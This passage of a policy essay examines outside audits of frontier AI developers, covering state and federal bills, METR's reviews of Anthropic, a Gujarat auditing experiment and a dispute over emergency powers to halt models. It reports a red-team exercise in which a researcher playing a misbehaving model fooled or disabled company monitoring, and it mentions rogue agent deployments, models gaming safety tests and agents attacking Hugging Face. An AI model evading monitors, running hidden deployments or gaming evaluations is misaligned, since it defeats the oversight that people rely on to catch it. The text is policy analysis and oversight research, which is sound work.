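An auditor working at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

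The Illinois act doesn't set an assurance level for audits. One auditor could compare Larkfield's records with its promises without examining the model. Another could rerun some of Larkfield's tests to check whether it had reported the scores honestly. Both could conclude that Larkfield had "substantially complied", and a reader would have to study each auditor's description of its method to notice the difference. Stating the assurance level at the top of each report would help.

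Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could gain business from audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They nevertheless acknowledge that at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, few looked at how a company was run, and some depended on developers for funding as well as access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, giving a personal view, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing for one of the main dangers, which is that a model would try to escape human control. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would do this, and good scores on the existing tests may only show that the model has learned to game them. Companies' claims about it are also too vague to verify. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate as scientists do and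 publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists could judge the conclusions and see which evaluators were competent.

This is a good reason not to treat an adequacy assessment as a certificate of safety, but it hardly affects compliance audits, which mostly check records.

### What METR learned inside developers

METR's reviews of Anthropic provide the best evidence so far of what outsiders can find. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a staff survey. In May METR (2026) published a review objecting that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed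 if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Meta took part even though it had no agreement for federal reviews.

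As part of that study, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which correspond roughly to the reasoning a model writes as it works. Someone who only read Anthropic's description of its monitoring could not have learned this.

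In October, METR staff took on a harder subject, *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had probably been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They could not rule out misalignment, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for ruling it out with confidence. They also weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.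 If limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as Anthropic builds better models.

The three reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the examples withheld from the public lowered their opinion of the company's monitoring. But this was a limited test of access. They worked only from the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". The older terms they worked under also let Anthropic veto publication, though it did not redact any of their review.

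METR got much deeper access for two documents it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

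METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk from that second study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material, and it used that right. It also said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

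METR therefore learned more from deeper access, but the public was less able to check its reasoning. Cotra wrote in September that a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident could interpret it about as well as its authors could. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can do that with the November assessment. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

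### When the developer chooses and pays

The Illinois act bars fees that depend on the result of an audit, but an auditor will still think about next year's contract. Suppose a firm charges Larkfield $3 million a year and hopes to keep the work for five years. If Larkfield drops the firm after a critical first report, the firm loses the $12 million it hoped to earn over the next four years. It can protect that income without lying, by accepting a doubtful explanation or deciding that a skipped test was not a "material" deviation. Larkfield doesn't have to threaten anyone, since auditors will notice which firms developers rehire.

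Brundage and colleagues cite the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in frontier AI, where the whole market may be fewer than ten clients.

METR relies on donors, so it has less reason to worry about losing a fee, but ties to a company can also be social. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given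 them.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against this view, since an organization that wanted to please the company would be unlikely to call the company's evidence inadequate. But readers can't tell whether METR would have been harsher without those ties. METR could reduce this doubt by not letting staff review developers with whom they have close personal connections.

Economists have tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants in highly polluting industries had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting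 Firms*.

They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system and left the others to choose and pay their auditors as before. The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

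Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The cuts came mostly from the worst polluters.

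Some auditors worked under both systems during the experiment and reported more honestly under the new one. They had known how to measure pollution all along. A state that only tests auditors' competence, as Illinois largely does, could therefore still get false reports.

The effect may be smaller in AI. Gujarat's auditors worked in an obscure market where false reports had become routine, whereas journalists and rival researchers will read the first audit of OpenAI closely. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment and repeat checks.

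The repeat checks would be hard to copy for some kinds of AI audit. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the reading with a legal limit, and a second compliance auditor at Larkfield could likewise look up the date of the virology quiz. But two honest biologists might disagree about whether the quiz was good enough, so their disagreement would not prove that either had gone easy on the company. Gujarat's plants also knew that the regulator could punish them, which gave them a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly.

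### Who picks the auditor?

California has decided to vet AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

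Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not conduct a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Illinois will require its developers to have auditors in 2028, but it has no list of approved ones.

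AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would have California assign embedded evaluators to the biggest spenders on frontier AI research, a step further than either state has taken.

| | Illinois act (SB 315) | California's SB 813 | California's AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| Must a large developer accept an outside check? | Yes | No | Yes |
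| Who decides which assessors are qualified? | The developer, applying the act's standards | The state | The state |
| Who picks the assessor for a given developer? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The state |

Official approval, whether from California or through the federal licenses in the FRONTIER Act, can keep incompetent assessors out of the market, but Larkfield could still choose the most lenient approved assessor. An assessor might stay honest for fear of losing its approval, and with it every client, but only if the government can detect leniency. Gujarat used repeat measurements for this.

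Under AB 1, state officials would choose the evaluator instead of Larkfield. They would need to know enough to pick someone who understands virology, and to resist pressure from politicians who wanted a friendlier or harsher evaluator. Larkfield might also be less open with a stranger than with evaluators it had invited. Bank examiners work under similar conditions, but they have had many decades to establish what a bank must show them.

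The bill would also give embedded evaluators more to check. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. They would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan notes that it is unclear whether the past year's incidents, including the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, were serious enough to require a report under California's current law. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. An embedded evaluator could notice an incident that the company had decided not to report.

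Early reactions from developers' staff were favorable. The day after the bill appeared, Mowshowitz listed Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI among its supporters and reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it urgent and hoped Google would back it. These were personal views, not company positions. California's attorney general is also a sponsor of the bill, and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author.

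Anthropic would find AB 1 hard to oppose, because Amodei called on governments in September to require embedded evaluators. OpenAI could object that it prefers federal rules. Lehane argued that month that Congress could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, their security and their access to highly sensitive information. But he also supported SB 813 as a way for California to help build a national system in the meantime, and state-assigned evaluators could be part of that system.

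### How many auditors are there?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three organizations that were working with the company in October: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face and others. METR is one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, so together the two companies have publicly named six outside organizations. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes use evaluators without naming them, so the total number of capable evaluators is higher. The US and British governments also have their own testing centers.

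Few of the six could do a whole audit alone. SecureBio specializes in biology, and Goodfire in the inner workings of models. Some also have business ties that could disqualify them. Goodfire announced in April 2025 that Anthropic had invested in it, so the Illinois ban on financial interests would prevent it from auditing Anthropic unless Anthropic no longer holds that stake. Accenture formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services that use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on that income, but Enron's auditor also sold consulting to the company it was supposed to check.

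Few developers will need an auditor. Besides Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, the Illinois act will probably cover Microsoft, Amazon and xAI if they have trained a model above the computing threshold, which would make seven. Demand for outside checks may grow even without new laws. Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, writes that the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

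If seven developers each needed a team the size of METR's six-person group at Anthropic, the total would be 42 people. If each also needed separate teams of six for biology and cybersecurity, the total would be 126. These are small numbers for a profession, since a large accounting firm employs hundreds of thousands. Recruiting them would be difficult because people who can test a frontier model can usually earn much more by working for a developer.

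There should be enough auditors for the Illinois audits in 2028. Checking records and internal controls is ordinary work for an accounting firm, and the act lets a firm qualify by contracting with technical experts. It would be much harder to staff adequacy assessments every four months, as the Massachusetts Senate has proposed, or to embed evaluators at every large developer if AB 1 passed soon. The trade groups are therefore right that auditors would be scarce under the stricter proposals, but that objection is probably wrong for the Illinois law, which they asked Governor Pritzker to veto.

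METR credits its donors for its recent hiring, while developers will pay for the Illinois audits. Donors can support work that no company would buy, but they can also lose interest, and a legal duty that lasts for decades needs steadier funding. A central fund that collected fees from developers and paid the auditors, as in Gujarat, would be steadier and would also reduce the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own auditors.

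Auditors also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit for running public models. In May it saw attackers probing its systems and trying to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them, so a thief might prefer to attack the evaluator than any one developer. Any state that approves auditors should test their security as well as their knowledge of AI.

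### How to test the auditors

Regulators could find out how good auditors are by checking their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that has supervised US accounting firms since the Enron scandal. This body could send a second team to repeat part of each Illinois audit without seeing the first team's results. If the teams often disagreed about simple facts, such as whether Larkfield had skipped a test, NetChoice would have been right to call the audits theater.

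Agreement between the two teams would not be enough, because both might miss the same problem. With the consent of a few senior managers, the supervisor could plant faults for auditors to find, such as altered test records or a switched-off monitor. An audit firm that found 18 of 20 faults would deserve much more trust than one that found 5.

Judgments about danger are harder to score. Evaluators could write down how likely they think particular events are in the next six months, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and later publish the forecasts alongside the outcomes. Catastrophes are too rare to test forecasts, but 2026 produced enough smaller incidents to start testing them.

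Seven developers are too few for an experiment like Gujarat's, in which researchers compared hundreds of factories. A state could instead let each developer choose its auditor in some years and assign one in others, in random order, and plant similar faults every year for the auditors to find. If the chosen auditors found as many faults as the assigned ones and reported them as plainly, there would be little reason to stop developers from choosing their auditors.

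## What should happen when an auditor finds a serious danger?

If an auditor in Illinois found that a model could help someone start an epidemic, nobody could use the audit law to take it offline. Supporters of stronger checks disagree about who should have that power. Hassabis would eventually have models kept off the US market until they passed their tests, while OpenAI's June blueprint would let a developer release a model against the government's advice.

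Two proposals for federal law from 2026 answer this in more detail. Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model and defend the decision in court later. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before anyone stopped the model.

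### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Every large frontier developer would need a yearly compliance audit. The clause shares much of the Illinois wording, but it gives the auditor a right of access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. A developer that skipped the audit or broke its own safety framework could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its planned tests and methods. Commerce would have to approve the methods.

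The IVO would carry out an adequacy assessment that includes models the developer uses only internally. Unlike the three state laws, the bill sets a standard for acceptable risk. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

That standard could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model from Larkfield, the invented developer with the weak virology quiz, was expected to produce benefits worth $50 billion but had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so an IVO that only compared the two figures would approve the model. Larkfield would collect part of the benefit, while strangers would bear most of the risk. In practice, nobody could estimate either figure with much confidence.

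The IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the text first. The bill then sets deadlines:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
- Within another 7 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends that opinion to Commerce and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

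Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time. That assessment could repeat the IVO's work, just as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

The bill doesn't explicitly require a developer to accept the IVO's advice. Larkfield could reply on time that it planned to do very little, and even if the IVO called that inadequate, Larkfield wouldn't have broken any rule that carries a penalty. Commerce might require some corrections through regulations. Otherwise, the government's main remedy would be an emergency order.

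### Emergency orders

If the IVO decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", which seems to cover a model that could already cause a disaster even if nobody is known to be planning one.

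The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if there was no time. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed.

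Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are large enough to give developers a reason to obey. If a model earned Larkfield $200 million a year, obeying a 45-day suspension would cost about $25 million in revenue, while disobeying for three days could cost up to $30 million in fines.

The IVO would have broad immunity, but developers would get no similar protection. Victims of a disaster could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need stronger proof than most civil cases require. An IVO that had followed the bill and Commerce's rules could not lose such a case.

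This immunity makes sense because a single catastrophe could produce claims far larger than a small nonprofit could pay or insure against, and few organizations would accept the work without it. But immunity also removes one reason to be careful.

The bill relies on the IVO's license instead. Commerce would have to revoke the license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. But an IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable fault, and readers might then miss the recommendation that mattered.

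### What Anthropic's draft would change

Anthropic's draft would also require outsiders to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but its evaluators would only have to register with Commerce. Hashim explains that they could certify their own qualifications. Commerce would have no power to set standards for them, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Under the bill described in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), a model could be stopped only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

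*一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the draft, says that the Commerce Department would take its case to the federal district court in Washington, DC, and that other federal agencies could not halt a frontier model on their own. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
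|---|---|---|
| Who can assess the largest developers | Organizations with a Commerce license | Evaluators that register and certify themselves |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours after the IVO concludes that it exists | 72 hours after the evaluator completes the assessment |
| Dangers that can justify a stop | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
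| Who can stop the model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| When a court reviews the evidence | After a final order | Before any stop |
| How the court treats Commerce's judgment | Overturns it only if it is unreasonable or unlawful | Decides afresh |

### One dangerous finding under both texts

Suppose Larkfield has grown enough to count as very large. On 1 March, an assessor finds that a novice can get working instructions for growing and spreading a lethal virus from Larkfield's model by splitting the request into harmless-looking questions. Larkfield insists that its filter is good enough and keeps the model online.

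Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would have to tell the Secretary by 4 March. If the Secretary agreed that the danger was urgent, Larkfield could receive a provisional order on 5 March and would have to obey it at once. The order might block only questions about dangerous viruses, and it would have to state what Larkfield must do to get the restriction lifted. If Larkfield built a better filter in a week, it could apply for release, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

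If Larkfield disputed the danger, it could ask Commerce for a hearing by 15 March, and the Secretary would have to decide by 14 April. A final order might follow on 15 April. Larkfield could ask a judge to review the evidence only after that order, though it could bring a constitutional challenge earlier. By 15 April, the model would have been restricted for about six weeks on Commerce's own authority.

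Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator's 72 hours to report would begin when it completes the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If the evaluator found the problem in the first week of a six-week assessment, Commerce might not hear about it for another five weeks. A responsible evaluator would probably report it sooner, but one that wanted to keep Larkfield's business could wait.

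Commerce could not simply rely on the evaluator's finding, so it would then have to prepare its own detailed case. The model would stay online while Commerce prepared the case and a judge considered it. Larkfield's lawyers could argue that the risk was not imminent, since nobody had tried to make the virus, and that customers would lose a useful product. A federal judge can act on an urgent request within hours, but this judge would have to settle a technical dispute between virologists without deferring to either the evaluator or the government.

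If the assessor had instead found instructions for a nerve agent, Commerce could not have used the draft's procedure, because the draft does not list chemical weapons. The FRONTIER Act would cover them.

Neither procedure would help much if Larkfield had already published the model's weights, though an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to later versions that Larkfield built from the model.

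### What the critics say

Safety advocates attacked the draft within days of publication, and several said it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim collected the main objections.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, objected to the lack of licensing. He predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Gujarat experiment supports his prediction. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could at least take away a lenient IVO's license, whereas Anthropic's draft would give the department no standards to enforce.

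Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the rival bill's June predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it was harmful overall because it would preempt state laws.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Anthropic's draft had made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the judge to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model online. A judge would surely consider that harm anyway, since the case would be about a possible catastrophe. Still, Larkfield's lawyers would have an advantage over Commerce's because only they could cite the statute to support their argument about harm.

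Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Today, a state attorney general could at least ask a state court to suspend a model under general laws against endangering the public. If Calvin is right, the draft would give Commerce a narrow power but take a broader, untested one from the states.

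Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, objected that the draft could not adapt. If Congress displaces state safety laws, Purser said, it should at least create a system "that can evolve in time". Under the draft, Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. That is awkward in a proposal from Anthropic, because Amodei had complained in June that Congress can take several years to pass a law.

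The thresholds for blocking also drew criticism. 陈 observed that no publicly known AI incident had met them. That doesn't prove they are too high, since a blocking power is meant to be used before 50 people die. But agencies usually point to smaller accidents to argue that a disaster is likely. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so Commerce might have struggled to convince a judge that a billion-dollar attack was imminent.

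Hashim did find that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It has good provisions on AI companies' security, and it covers failures to contain a model and the use of AI to automate AI research.

### Anthropic's reply

When Politico reported on the draft, an Anthropic spokesperson defended it as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a fuller and more apologetic answer, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

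Cimino said that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He defended the court's role, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He said a judge should therefore apply a meaningful standard, but "the bar can't be so high that the power ...". He compared the procedure to existing laws on urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals.

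The comparison with workplaces is accurate but incomplete. When a US workplace poses an immediate danger of death, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court to restrain the employer, but the judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without first hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz also objects that a factory accident is an ordinary danger, while some mistakes with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

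The comparison with aviation, which Amodei preferred in June, also supports Mowshowitz's position, because the FAA can ground an aircraft without a judge's approval. It grounded the Boeing 737 Max by emergency order in March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people.

Cimino replied that Anthropic had copied the limits for blocking a model from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. But California uses these figures to decide which risks a developer must plan for and report. A high limit does less harm there, because a developer that plans for large disasters will probably prevent some smaller ones too. Under the draft, the same figures decide whether anyone may stop a model, so the government could not stop one because of a danger that might kill 40 people.

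Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Cimino said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. If Congress took up that idea, a state could supply the evaluator standards missing from the draft.

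Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a revised draft since then, but its position has changed. On 30 November, Amodei asked for a government power to block training and internal use as well as release. The FRONTIER Act already covers all three. In another passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Under that rule, Larkfield's victims could sue even if an evaluator had approved its safeguards.

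On 7 December, Amodei distanced himself from the October text, saying that he had not read it, that it was less than a formal bill, and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also admitted to mistakes in the process. This fits poorly with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the draft's policies. Anyone negotiating with Anthropic now has better reason to rely on Amodei's November principles, but those are an outline, and many of the disputes about the draft were over details such as deadlines and the burden of proof.

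### Could a government misuse the power to stop models?

The best argument for involving a judge is that an official might stop a model for the wrong reason. A president's allies could punish a company whose chief executive had criticized the administration, or help one company by suspending a rival's product the week it launches. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) notes that Amodei, in his June essay, wanted to limit the blocking power to four risks and add safeguards against political favoritism.

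Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon early in 2026, when officials labeled the company a "supply chain risk" to national security. Faegre Drinker's *national policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments* calls the label unprecedented. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March it won a preliminary victory in federal court in California.

A second conflict involved the Commerce Department. On 12 June, just after Amodei's essay appeared, Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Commerce lifted these export controls within three weeks. CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs and Trump Lifts Export Controls* lists documents on the decision, including a 30 June letter from Commerce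 Secretary Howard Lutnick and Anthropic's announcement that it was redeploying Fable 5.

The episode shows that the government can already restrict a leading model quickly, without an auditor's finding or a new law. Mowshowitz concludes that Congress should replace this improvised power with a formal one. He thinks the June controls permanently damaged US relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. Anthropic could reasonably draw a different lesson, because the FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the same official whose department had just cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

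It is less clear that either text would have protected Anthropic in June. The FRONTIER Act would bar everyone in the executive branch, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. That would have helped if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of Commerce's reason, but Commerce could have given a different reason, such as competition with China. Even under the bill's procedure, a provisional order can last 45 days, so the June restrictions could have begun and ended before a judge examined the evidence.

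Anthropic's draft would protect developers from orders by other agencies. But Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, it would have made it harder to stop Larkfield's virus instructions, but officials could still have used the kind of power they had used against Anthropic.

### Stopping first and judging soon

If officials act in good faith, there is a strong case for stopping a model before the dispute is settled. Suppose Larkfield's model earns $200 million a year, or about $550,000 a day. Suppose also that, if the assessor is right about the virus instructions, each day online brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected loss would then be $10 million a day, so stopping the model would be worthwhile even if only one such alarm in fifteen were correct.

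If the government acts in bad faith, however, the harm to the public from a wrongful order might be much greater than Larkfield's lost revenue, because other developers would learn to avoid offending the administration. A court can help by requiring evidence from an official who may have none, though it is less useful for judging questions of virology.

Congress could combine the two approaches. The Secretary's order could take effect at once but lapse after seven days unless a judge found that it had a reasonable basis in the evidence. The judge could appoint an independent expert and hear from the assessor directly. If the alarm was false, Larkfield would lose about $4 million, compared with more than $22 million over the six weeks it might wait under the FRONTIER Act. Unlike Anthropic's draft, this approach would protect the public from the first day.

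A faster hearing would not stop officials from using the power as a threat, a danger that Mowshowitz takes seriously. A Secretary could hint at an order in a private call, and a developer that gave in would never reach a judge. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to tell Congress about each emergency order within three days. Congress could extend that requirement to orders the Secretary only threatens to issue.

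## Do principles or interests explain the positions?

Anthropic and OpenAI probably accept outside checks because they believe AI could be dangerous, but their interests better explain which checks they accept and who they want to run them. The evidence for this is indirect. Outsiders can't observe why a company took a position, but they can observe its behavior, which should differ depending on its motives.

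An audit law can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. If Larkfield, the invented developer with the weak virology quiz, supported audits only to burden a rival, its auditor would still discover that Larkfield had skipped a test. Motives matter because they help predict whether a company will keep its position once audits become expensive. They also affect how much legislators should trust claims that only the company can check.

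| Possible explanation | Behavior that would support it | Behavior that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about risk | Accepting costly checks, and asking for stricter ones as the danger grows | Weakening a proposal while calling the danger greater |
| Competitive advantage | Favoring rules that the company already meets and its rivals don't | Asking for rules that would cost it more than its rivals |
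| Fear of liability or of officials' discretion | Preferring disclosure to lawsuits, and fixed rules to an agency's judgment | Asking for a broad government power to stop models |
| Political calculation | Moving when voters, staff or legislators move | Keeping a position after it becomes unpopular |
| Response to events | Changing soon after an event, in a way that addresses it | Changing before the event |

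### Belief about risk

Leaders who describe the danger in similar terms want different laws. Hassabis and Amodei have both warned about biological threats and a "race to the bottom". But Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047 in 2024, as the Future of Life Institute records, and Google has resisted the Massachusetts evaluations that Anthropic praised. A company that fears a catastrophe will therefore support a mandate only if it also thinks that testers are ready and that legislators can write sensible rules.

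Belief may explain Meta's position too. In his August essay, Zuckerberg worried most about a few institutions controlling the technology, and someone with that fear would distrust rules that make open models harder to publish. That belief also serves Meta's interests, because the company gives models away.

Actions that go against a company's interests are better evidence of its principles than its essays are. Anthropic let METR publish a critical review that it could have vetoed. But in February it dropped its promise to pause, and in October it circulated a draft bill that was weaker than one already before Congress. Hashim found the draft hard to excuse because an Anthropic co-founder had recently said that AI might be fully improving itself within a year. Amodei has since said he had not read the text. If so, the draft reveals little about his beliefs, but it is good evidence of what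 Anthropic's staff in Washington thought the company wanted.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the dropped promise.

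Amodei's essay of 30 November is relevant to both charges. He rejected a pause but proposed a legal limit on how far AI can improve itself, which would bind Anthropic. A company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to ask for that limit, unless it expected Congress to refuse. But until such a law exists, Anthropic decides for itself how fast to go, so the charge of racing is still credible. Anthropic's freedom to set its own pace is also an argument for audits, because it gives people who distrust the company's judgment more reason to want an outsider to check it.

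### Competitive advantage

Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators when it asked governments to require them of its rivals. In August 2025, OpenAI proposed that California let developers comply through steps OpenAI had already taken or promised.

Anthropic's other requests also fit this explanation. When Anthropic (2026) announced a political donation on 21 July, it called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). It said these measures would keep democracies ahead of authoritarian governments. They would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the requests don't show which reason matters more to the company.

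Other actions are harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic's proposed computing threshold might cover more of its own models than of its rivals'. OpenAI backed the Illinois audit six months before it announced its embedded assessors, so it was not trying to impose on others a burden it had already accepted. Lehane wrote in September that frontier safety rules should not become a way to regulate open models, although open models compete with OpenAI's leading products.

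Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois audit, and they can't both have expected it to hurt the other more. They could still have expected it to hurt a third company, such as Meta.

### Fear of lawsuits and of officials

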